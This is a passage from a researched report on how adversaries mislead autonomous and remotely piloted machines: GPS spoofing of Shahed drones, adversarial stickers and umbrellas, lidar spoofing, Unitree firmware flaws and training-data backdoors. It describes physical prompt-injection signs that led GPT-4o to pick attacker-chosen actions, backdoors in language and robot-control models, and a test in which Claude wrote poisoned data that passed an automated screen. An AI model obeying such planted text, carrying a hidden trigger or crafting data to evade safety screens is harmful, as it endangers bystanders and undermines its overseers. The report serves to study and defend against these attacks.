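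By late 2024 Ukraine was sending these drones false GPS positions to make them veer off course, according to John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, in an interview for *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024). The results are hard to count. Ukraine's Air Force reports how many drones it shot down and how many were "lost", meaning that it didn't shoot them down and they didn't reach their targets. ISW's analysts use such reports, as does Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII*, which checks them against ISW's. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* (Welsch) continues the same database. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), written for another American institute, compiles monthly launches and hits. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, separately counted drones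 that entered Belarus.

| Date | What the count found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 23 of 105 drones "lost" (22%) | Ukrainian reports, via ISW and Vakulina |
| November 2024 | 151 drones entered Belarus, up from 9 in July | Belarusian Hajun Project, via Vakulina |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 50 of 110 drones "lost" (45%) | Ukrainian reports, via ISW and Vakulina |
| 9 July 2025 | Electronic warfare stopped 57% of 728 drones | Kyiv Dialogue, from Air Force reports |
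| December 2025 | 17% of 5,131 drones hit something, up from about 3% in January | Anokhin |
| May 2026 | 25% of the drones that got past the defences missed their targets, up from 2% in autumn 2025 | Welsch |

None of these figures measures spoofing alone. A drone may be "lost" because of jamming, a fault or an empty tank, and Kyiv Dialogue's figure covers all electronic warfare. About half the drones Russia launched in mid-2025 were decoys with no explosives. Welsch links the misses in May 2026 to the growing number of drones and doesn't give spoofing as the cause.

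The Belarusian count is the most useful one because it doesn't come from either side in the war and it shows where some of the drones went. Of the 151 drones that crossed the border in November 2024, 148 were Shaheds. Ukraine's president said Russia had launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones that month, so those counted in Belarus were at most 6% of the total. The true number may have been higher. The monitors reported that Belarusian authorities suppressed news of crashes and once detained a man whose security camera had filmed one. Jamming alone could have made some of the drones drift across the border, but it is less likely to explain a seventeenfold rise in four months.

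### How much control spoofing gives

Most accounts from Ukraine describe drones getting lost rather than an adversary steering them. The commander of a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit told Shulman (2026), in *Як «Ліма» збиває ракети з курсу*, that drones and missiles change course when his unit interferes with them, then wander or circle until they run out of fuel or someone shoots them down. His crews don't see the targets being hit and rely on commanders elsewhere to analyse how the drones behaved.

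Oleh Katkov, an analyst at Defense Express, told Kyiv Post that a Shahed circles because it loses its satellite signal inside the zone of interference and flies past its target. Once it leaves the zone and can determine its position again, it turns round and flies back in. A pilot would presumably give up after a few attempts, but a drone following a fixed rule keeps circling.

A few reports suggest that spoofing can give an attacker more control. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports that spoofing had tricked some Shaheds into landing. That would come close to what Iran claimed to have done, but "some" gives little idea of how often it works. h.ua's *«Ліма» відхилила дві російські балістичні ракети від об'єкта в Києві* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that in early 2026 a Ukrainian system called Lima deflected two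 ballistic missiles heading for a government site in Kyiv, and that both fell into the river Dnipro. The account comes from the unit that operates Lima. Ukrainian and Western experts told the Journal that such systems can disrupt missile attacks, although Russian missiles repeatedly broke through Kyiv's defences that year.

The wartime record may understate how much control is possible, because Ukraine only needs an attacking drone to miss and has little reason to put effort into choosing exactly where it goes. Still, the public evidence shows far more diverted or crashed drones than precisely steered ones. The Texas experiments suggest this is because steering requires continuously tracking the drone's true position, which is hard for one drone at night and harder for a hundred.

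Spoofing gives an attacker only weak control, but a false satellite signal can affect every receiver in the area that accepts it. During one attack, navigation apps in Kyiv showed users as being in Peru, and Ukraine's General Staff warned that its electronic warfare could disrupt the clocks on phones. Spoofing is therefore an exception to Templeton's argument that attacks on sensors don't scale, but a limited one, because a spoofer has to keep transmitting and affects only one region. It also works much better on a drone that relies only on satellites for its position than on a car that can check its position against a stored map.

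### Putting the link back

Russian designers responded to Ukraine's interference partly by returning some control to human operators. During 2025 a growing share of Shaheds carried cameras and radio modems that let an operator adjust the route and evade interceptors in real time. Anokhin lists this among the reasons more of them got through, along with better antennas and shorter routes, but he considers the number of drones the most important reason. He also suggests that the need for special equipment and trained operators may have helped stop launches from growing.

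Other changes replaced satellite navigation with different methods. Shaheds often navigated by mobile phone masts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses*. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that by October 2026 some also compared the ground with stored map images.

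A restored link can be attacked like any other. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret" says his unit sends Russian drones false commands while pretending to be their operators. For a time, the unit could make a drone disconnect from its controller and fall to the ground. This is better evidence of false commands being used in war than the Predator or Creech cases, although here too the result was a crash.

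Kyiv now has one electronic "dome" against drones that use GPS and another against radio-controlled drones, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Russian drones over the city therefore have to pick targets with their onboard systems. Beskrestnov said on 2 December 2026 that they were striking Kyiv practically "at random". That day's attack killed at least nine people and injured 49, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

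Beskrestnov has an interest in presenting the defences as effective, but his description fits both sides of the argument about autonomy. The drones that guided themselves were the hardest to divert. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring them down nor redirect them. Supporters of disconnected machines would predict this. But once the drones had lost satellite navigation and contact with their operators, nobody on either side could choose what they hit or call them off, which is closer to what Scharre feared.

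### Defences in 2026

In 2012 Shepard and colleagues saw no quick, easy and cheap fix for spoofing. They wanted civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg) to pass laboratory tests in which the navigation system had to withstand or detect a false signal. They also wanted satellites to authenticate civilian signals, which was then at least several years away.

Galileo has offered such a service since July 2025. Its satellites add a tag, computed with a secret key, to the navigation data and publish the key a little later. A receiver stores the tag and checks it once the key arrives. A forger who makes up new data can't compute the right tag in time. The service is free, but older receivers ignore the tags. It authenticates the data but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance, so a careful designer will add other checks. Military codes protect the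 whole signal, but they bring the key-management problem Schneier described, which would be very hard to solve for millions of delivery drones.

An array of several small antennas can also protect a receiver by detecting where interference comes from and reducing reception from that direction. This works because real satellites are spread across the sky, while interference tends to come from a few places on or near the ground. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage is temporary. Russian drones went from four-element arrays to 32-element ones, and Lima's developers responded with a new version within three months, according to h.ua. Welsch reports that Russia was still getting modern arrays from China in 2026 despite alleged export restrictions.

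Inertial sensors measure the machine's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a false satellite signal doesn't affect them. The machine adds up its own movements to estimate its position, and can reject a satellite position that doesn't fit. But small errors build up. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at² after t seconds. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the estimate is 1.8 metres off after one minute and 180 metres off after ten. So an inertial system is good at detecting a sudden false jump in the satellite position and at covering a short gap in the signal, but a cheap one can't guide a drone through hours of interference.

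A machine that detects a false signal also needs a safe way to respond. A delivery drone can land if it has a clear view of the ground, and a ship can slow down and ask its crew or owner for help. Detection doesn't help a drone whose only fallback is to fly home by satellite navigation.

Navigation by camera removes the need for a satellite signal. The machine compares camera images with stored ones and corrects its position whenever it recognises a place, which also stops inertial errors from growing. This method works less well where there is little to recognise. Welsch notes that Ukraine's interceptor drones have trouble finding their way over open water, especially in fog. An adversary can also try to deceive the camera or the software that interprets its images.

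## Deceived cameras and lidar: how far laboratory attacks reach real machines

A machine that steers by its own cameras takes in data from strangers even with every radio switched off, because anyone can put something in front of a camera. For nearly ten years researchers have shown that learned vision models can misidentify objects that people recognize correctly, but until recently few of them tried this on cars or drones that people can buy.

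### Why a model misreads what a person reads correctly

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A vision model multiplies and adds these numbers in many steps to calculate a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the calculation until the scores are right for the example pictures. Training doesn't require the model to use the features a person would use, such as the eight sides of a stop sign and the word on it, so the model may rely partly on patterns that people don't notice.

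An adversarial example exploits such patterns. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them shifts a model's score by 0.00001. Random changes to all of them mostly cancel out, so the score typically moves by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses every change to push the score the same way, it moves by 10. Real models are more complicated, but *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to small pixel changes. A model can therefore cope with dust and poor light, yet fail on a picture that someone has altered on purpose.

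An attacker at the roadside has to print a pattern on a sticker, poster or other object because they can't edit pixels inside the camera. The pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Attackers also rarely have a copy of the model inside a commercial car, so they usually design the pattern on a model they do have and hope it also fools the one in the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

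In 2018 researchers published a method called RP2 that could make a vision model overlook a stop sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list its published success rates as 63.5% on the model it was designed for and 18.9% on an unfamiliar one. Its inventors did not try it on a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial sign-recognition system. Schneier (2019), in *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars*, described how researchers fooled a car's driver-advice system by using drones to project fake road signs for a tenth of a second, too briefly for people to notice.

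### Thirty attempts on cars from the showroom

These successes did not show how common the weakness was. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from 2023 or 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and tested three published methods of hiding signs from them, including RP2. The team had to rebuild the methods because none of the inventors had released their code. They designed each pattern on two academic models and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They then drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright sunlight. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and academic model. The team tried each combination three times.

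Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The transfer tests in the original papers averaged 51.6%. Both successful combinations fooled the stop-sign function of the same car, and none of the patterns affected its speed-limit function. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the four cars, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

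Success here meant that the car failed to warn its driver by displaying the sign, not that it drove itself through a stop sign.

Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is that some cars remember signs. They showed four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. Once such a car has recognised a sign, it stores the result until it has passed the sign's position.

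This makes a real sign harder to hide, because the pattern has to work every time the car looks, and a fake sign easier to pass off, because it has to work only once. Suppose a car gets five independent looks at a sign, and a pattern has a 50% chance of fooling it each time. The chance of hiding a real sign is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the chance of passing off a fake one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

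When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory in tests on academic models, RP2's success rate against a model that RP2's designers had full access to fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. For another method, they calculated that a fake sign would fool unfamiliar models 64% of the time, but a hidden one only 12%. They tested only hidden signs on the four real cars, so fake ones may well work more than 6.67% of the time.

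Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car the stickers fooled had it and the only car without it was never fooled. The sample is also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

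Even when an attack fools a vision model, the vehicle may drive normally. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which attacks made a model miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, because software for tracking, planning and control comes after the vision model.

Some newer designs replace that chain with a single model that turns images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested simulated printed patches against such planners, using recorded drives. For one planner, the patches raised the share of cases in which the car came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. But they never sent a car off the road or into the wrong lane, so the attacker could make the driving more dangerous but not choose where the car went.

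### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

A drone that follows a person by camera gives an attacker more control. The operator marks the person on a screen, and the software draws a box around them in each new frame. The drone flies to keep the box centred and the same size. If the box shrinks, the software interprets this as the person moving away, and the drone moves closer.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make a drone's tracking software shrink the box it draws around its target to a small part of the umbrella. If the box shrinks to half its width, the drone has to halve its distance from the target, for example from 12 metres to 6, to restore the box's size. As in the Texas GPS test, the control software responds correctly to a false measurement.

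For safety, the team did not fly its own prototype. An experimenter carried it towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The two patterns designed to keep drawing the drone in as it approached brought it within half a metre every time.

They then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. One drone, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The other two, very light models that follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones. In separate video tests, the patterns worked well up to about 20 metres.

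This is a takeover because the drone does what the adversary wants, but the adversary can only make it come closer. Xie and colleagues drew one drone close enough to catch it with a net. They point out that the "attacker" may be someone a stalker is following with a drone.

### Signs that a robot reads and obeys

Some experimental robots make decisions with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Because such a model can read signs, it may also obey them. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs written to misdirect these models. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which an AI model reads text in its surroundings as a person would but mistakes it for an instruction.

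Researchers tested whether signs could mislead two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, on three tasks: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do next, and picking out a particular car from the air. They designed each sign using one set of pictures and tested it on others. With a sign, GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted 71% of the time for landing, 82% for driving and 91% for picking out the car. Without one, it gave that answer at most 2% of the time. The signs had less effect on InternVL2.5, which gave the attacker's answer 51% to 67% of the time with a sign and 15% to 33% of the time without one.

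In full simulated flights, the drone always landed on a clear roof until the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof next to it. With the sign there, the drone went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. The team also printed signs for a small robot car with an obstacle in front of it. The signs raised the share of pictures for which GPT-4o generated a command to drive on from 4% to about 90%. One answer included a warning that the car might hit something, but still gave the command to proceed because of the sign.

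The attacker here got the machine to take a chosen action, such as landing on a particular roof. But none of these systems was a commercial vehicle. The team also assumed that an attacker would know the instructions the robot's designers had given the model and could test signs on it in advance. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, and these results don't show how current ones would respond.

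### Hiding a pedestrian from a laser

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. An attacker with a laser can hide an object by drowning out the real echoes, or create a phantom one by adding false echoes. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that neighbouring lidars don't interfere with each other, which also makes attacks harder.

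Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested newer lidars on a moving car. A person drove it at up to 60 km/h on a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside spoofing device targeted the lidar from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

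The team used a different method on a lidar that marks its pulses. At 60 km/h, this method hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres. The results at closer range are hard to interpret because, between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack.

Since a person was driving, these tests show what the software missed but not what a self-driving car would have done. To find that out, the team used a research vehicle with an older lidar and open-source driving software. When they hid an inflatable car from the vehicle, it crashed into the inflatable at no more than 5 km/h. While driving at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. Sato and colleagues add that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

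Phantom objects are probably a smaller danger for newer lidars. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents another attack of this kind, acknowledges that randomised timing may limit it. Protection is weaker against attacks that hide real objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that varied timing and marked pulses were not enough to stop software from missing pedestrians.

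| Study | What the researchers tested | What the attacker obtained | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars | A missed stop sign on one car | Approach from about 50 m |
| Xie and colleagues | Three consumer drones | An approach close enough for capture, or a crash | Flights starting at 2 m or 12 m |
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulations, street photographs and a small robot car | A chosen landing place, target or driving command | Within the camera's view |
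| Sato and colleagues | Newer lidars on a human-driven car | A missed pedestrian | Up to 110 m |
| Sato and colleagues | Research vehicle with an older lidar | A low-speed crash and a false stop | Up to about 40 m |

### Do these attacks scale?

Templeton argued that attacks on sensors don't scale, because each attack affects only the cars there to sense it. A reader of Schneier's post agreed that "physical attacks are inherently not very scalable" and added that they are hard to carry out anonymously. Another reader replied that people would presumably notice and report a repainted road. But they may not notice something that misleads only machines. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, 5.9% found the umbrella pattern suspicious.

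Templeton's claim holds for placing an object but not for designing it. Once a pattern works, anyone can print copies, and each copy may mislead every passing vehicle of the same model. Suppose 200 such cars a day pass an altered stop sign, the pattern always works, and the sign stays up for a week. One visit then causes cars to miss the sign 1,400 times. The sign still affects only local traffic, while a malicious update could reach a whole fleet at once.

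An attack design works on more machines when the machines are similar. The stickers in Wang's test fooled one function of one car. One umbrella pattern worked on drones from two manufacturers, but an umbrella can draw in only a drone that is following the person holding it. Sato's device tracks one lidar at a time. A fixed sign that fools a widely used driving model would affect the most vehicles, but nobody in these studies demonstrated one on a commercial self-driving car.

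### A pilot watching the same video

A remote pilot would probably read a stop sign correctly despite the stickers, and would be unlikely to land on debris because someone had posted a notice recommending it. A pilot with a camera view could also see a pedestrian whom an attacker had hidden from the lidar. Adversaries can also fool people with camouflage and decoys, but they need tricks that work on human eyes.

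The pilot also has to be paying attention and have time to act. In one of Xie's flights, a drone moved forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover six metres in about a second. The controller's screen showed the shrunken box, but an operator would have had only about that long to understand it and take over. None of these studies measured how often a pilot would manage this. The pilot's video also has to travel over a link, which an adversary can jam.

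### Defences and what they cost

Combining a camera with lidar helps only if the software gives both enough weight. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor one time in ten, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian, which works 1% of the time. Creating a phantom obstacle requires fooling at least one, which works 19% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the two figures swap. At low speed a missed pedestrian is clearly worse than a false stop, but on a motorway with traffic close behind, sudden braking is dangerous too.

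Existing systems that combine cameras and lidar may offer little protection. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives to simulate lidar attacks on nine detection models, only one of which combined camera and lidar. That model missed the target 68% of the time in the widest hiding attack, while the others missed it 50% to 77% of the time. In the hardest phantom test, it accepted 37% of the phantoms, and the others accepted 32% to 54%. The survey *SoK* (2025) traces how hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision when a combined system relies mainly on lidar. Such a system may disregard an object that its camera detects.

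Checks over time involve the same trade-off as the cars' memory for signs. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of one lidar model. The version that used one frame missed 77% of hidden vehicles and accepted 32% of phantoms, while the version that used four frames missed 59% and accepted 45%. They suspect that a training shortcut, which pastes copied objects into other scenes, makes models more likely to accept phantoms.

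An attacker who knows about a check may also design an attack to evade it. Xie and colleagues tested their patterns against three published methods of spotting inconsistent tracking. Adapting the patterns cut one method's alarm rate from 61% to 3%. Another method still raised the alarm 52% of the time, down from 89%, but it also flagged 66% of ordinary umbrellas.

Other defences work closer to the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip meant to accept only echoes of its own laser, using settings that change unpredictably with each shot, similar to authentication on a command link. *MirrorGuard* (2026) deals with phantoms that an attacker creates with a mirror. In nine real recordings it removed 96% of the false points, and in two ordinary drives it deleted none of the 64,006 points from real objects in the car's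 path. It wouldn't help against a laser that hides a pedestrian. For that, Sato and colleagues suggest software that recognises the unusual scatter of points from such an attack and slows the car.

Burbano and colleagues want the robot to decide whether a written sign's instruction is appropriate to its situation. They reject two simple remedies. Authentication works in a home with a few known people but not on a public street, and a car that ignored all text couldn't follow a road worker's sign. Their proposal leaves the decision with a model that an attacker may be able to mislead.

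A fixed rule outside the model would be harder to manipulate. As with remote advice to a robotaxi, the rule could let a sign make a vehicle more cautious but never let it override an obstacle that the sensors report. The robot car in Burbano's test would then have stayed still, if it had a separate sensor to detect the obstacle. A drone following a target could keep a minimum distance from people, measured by something other than the size of the tracking box. An attacker could still stop a car with a fake stop sign. A stored map of stop signs would protect the car if an attacker hid a real one, as long as nobody had tampered with the map.

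## Tampered firmware, suppliers and training data

An adversary can tamper with a map, a program or a vision model before the machine leaves the factory, without going near it or its radio. Tampered firmware threatens both remotely piloted and autonomous machines, while poisoned training data matters more as a learned model makes more of the decisions.

### From the supplier to the machine

A drone maker buys cameras, radios, motors and chips, many with their own firmware. Commercial drones generally use commodity parts with low-security supply chains, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, while makers of professional drones typically know and control where their components come from. The maker's developers write the rest of the software, and a build computer turns it into a file that the drone can run. The maker then signs the file and sends it as an update.

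To sign an update, the maker's computer calculates the file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then combines the fingerprint with a private key to produce the signature. Each machine holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so a thief who extracts it can't sign false updates for other machines. The shared secret keys that protect many command links are riskier in this respect, because anyone who extracts one can forge messages.

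As with the signed messages in Templeton's design, a valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are safe. If an intruder alters the program before the maker signs it, every machine will accept the altered version as genuine.

| Stage | How trust can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Parts supplier | A part arrives with altered firmware | A full list of components, and inspection of samples |
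| Developers | An insider adds hidden code | Review by a second person |
| Build computer | An intruder changes the program before signing | Separate builds on independent computers, then a comparison |
| Signing key | A thief signs a malicious update | A key kept in dedicated hardware, and several signers |
| Machine | It skips the check or accepts an old version with a known flaw | A check at every start, and a record of the oldest version allowed |

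Owners also have to decide how quickly to trust an update. The Canadian Centre advises them to update drones only when necessary, to do it on isolated systems, and to ask whether they can return to the previous version. Going back lets an owner undo a bad update, but an attacker may also use this function to reinstall a version with a known flaw. Makers can reduce this risk by blocking versions they know to be unsafe.

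### What researchers found in one company's robots

The best-documented recent case involves Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of several models. Owners set up Wi-Fi on the robots over a wireless connection protected by keys built into the firmware, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that all units shared the same keys, so a key taken from one robot worked on the rest. The robots also failed to check the setup data properly.

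The published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris warned that an attacker could instead, for example, install a hidden program that runs at every start, sends out data and blocks new firmware. He and Finisterre also said an infected robot could infect others nearby without anyone's help. The access they demonstrated makes these attacks plausible, but IEEE Spectrum doesn't report anyone carrying them out.

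INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. Such a score describes the danger to a single robot and doesn't account for how many share the flaw.

It isn't clear whether anyone created the flaw deliberately. Makris had earlier found what he called a backdoor (a hidden way in) on an older Unitree robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the US government's database entry for that backdoor. Makris wondered whether the company was introducing such flaws on purpose or developing its software sloppily, and considered both equally bad. Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July 2025. Nine days after they went public, the company announced it had completed most of the fixes.

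A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to gain full control of one of the company's humanoids. One attack starts over Bluetooth and can reach the computer that controls the robot's movement. At the end of August, no firmware release had been confirmed to fix either flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

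Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that a Unitree humanoid sent data about its sensors and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. This is spying rather than a takeover, and the transmissions alone don't show what the recipients wanted the data for.

Unitree's robots may not be worse than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on them because they are affordable and easy to get. He and his co-authors described the humanoid's security architecture as the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) also found sophisticated protections alongside critical flaws. If this is the best security in the industry, robots that nobody has examined probably have serious flaws too.

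### A pilot doesn't protect the firmware

None of these flaws depends on the robot making its own decisions. A remote pilot's orders pass through onboard software before they reach the motors. An intruder who controls that software can replace the orders and may also be able to send the pilot false video. Even a pilot who notices may have no way to regain control.

A remotely piloted machine also depends on the software in its control station. The Canadian Centre warns that drone management platforms rely on remote connections and cloud services, and that some use credentials that give access to more sensitive systems. A tampered update to a popular control app could affect many drones whose own firmware was untouched. The malware at Creech Air Force Base came in on portable drives, so even a control station cut off from the internet needs protection.

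An autonomous fleet also has computers for planning missions and distributing updates. Each machine can limit the instructions it accepts from them, as the robotaxi companies say their cars do with remote assistance, but that does not protect against tampering with the machine's own firmware.

The Canadian Centre recommends using a dedicated controller instead of a phone that is also used for other things. It also tells buyers to ask for a list of software components and an independent vulnerability assessment. These measures make sense for both autonomous and remotely piloted machines.

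### How a model learns a backdoor

A learned model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model reproduces its examples. If some examples pair a trigger, such as a particular symbol, with a wrong answer, the model may learn to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. It can stay accurate on everything else, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

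An attacker who poisons the training data has an advantage over one who puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign. The sticker has to exploit a weakness the model already has, and in Wang's tests on real cars it usually failed. Poisoning creates the weakness in advance, in every machine that receives the model.

Attackers can also alter a model's weights directly, without tampering with its training data. The weights are stored in a file that, like firmware, passes through suppliers, hosting services and update servers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in two platforms that host AI models. Intruders could have used flaws of this kind to modify customers' models.

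*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started to find backdoors in AI models. In it, Reese and colleagues point out that developers rely heavily on public datasets and pre-trained models, which no single organisation can fully check. Some datasets, for example, are spread over many web domains, and the owners sometimes let a domain expire. A new owner could then replace the material, and developers who still trusted the source would download it. A carmaker that records its own driving data avoids this danger, unless it starts from a model that someone else trained on data from the web.

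### How little poison may be enough

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. If that share determines whether an attack works, large models seem fairly safe, because the attacker would have to poison a huge amount of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

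Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch to test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

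The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team further trained, or fine-tuned, existing models. The backdoor in these models made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to take over a robot. Producing gibberish is closer to stopping a machine than to commanding it, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally do afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

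### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean training data made a backdoor much stronger. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never did this. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts they tried.

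The suggested explanation is that clean examples let the model connect the hidden behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task as a whole. Finding the cause of an allergy is similar. Someone who always orders prawns at a certain restaurant and always gets a rash can't tell whether to blame the prawns or something else about the restaurant. If they then eat there several times without prawns and stay well, they will suspect the prawns.

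Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the strength of the backdoor when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. There are p poisoned examples and n clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. This is near the 72% in the experiment, but the constants are illustrative, so the match is weak support for the theory. The formula also can't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data.

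The effect also appeared outside language, in a small model that reads handwritten digits. Clean data raised the rate at which a trigger caused errors from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the researchers had never poisoned. The experiments were limited because the language models were small, the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and they tested fine-tuning but not the much longer initial training. Unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect.

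A batch of data can look harmless when tested alone and still create a backdoor in the final mixture. Screening each example may not be enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude write training data that would pass an automated screen but make a small research model behave badly. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the screen. The screen was similar to one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

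### A robot arm with a hidden task

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in three such models. When a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a certain phrase, the backdoor was meant to make the robot abandon its task and carry out a whole sequence of movements the attacker had chosen.

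In simulation, the attack worked 58.4% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the set of tasks. On a real laboratory arm, it worked about half the time, nearly as often as the arm completed its normal task (about 60%).

An earlier type of backdoor, which only made the robot fail, succeeded at least 98% of the time on average on each model in simulation. That figure includes failures that would have happened without the backdoor. Still, the gap fits the evidence from GPS spoofing, where attackers found it much easier to crash a drone than to steer it.

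The study shows that poisoned training data can produce a full takeover, since the arm did what the attacker wanted. But the researchers controlled the training, whereas an outsider would first have to get poisoned examples into a company's data. The attacker would also have to place the object and influence the instruction. None of the tests involved a car or a drone.

### Why a learned backdoor is hard to find

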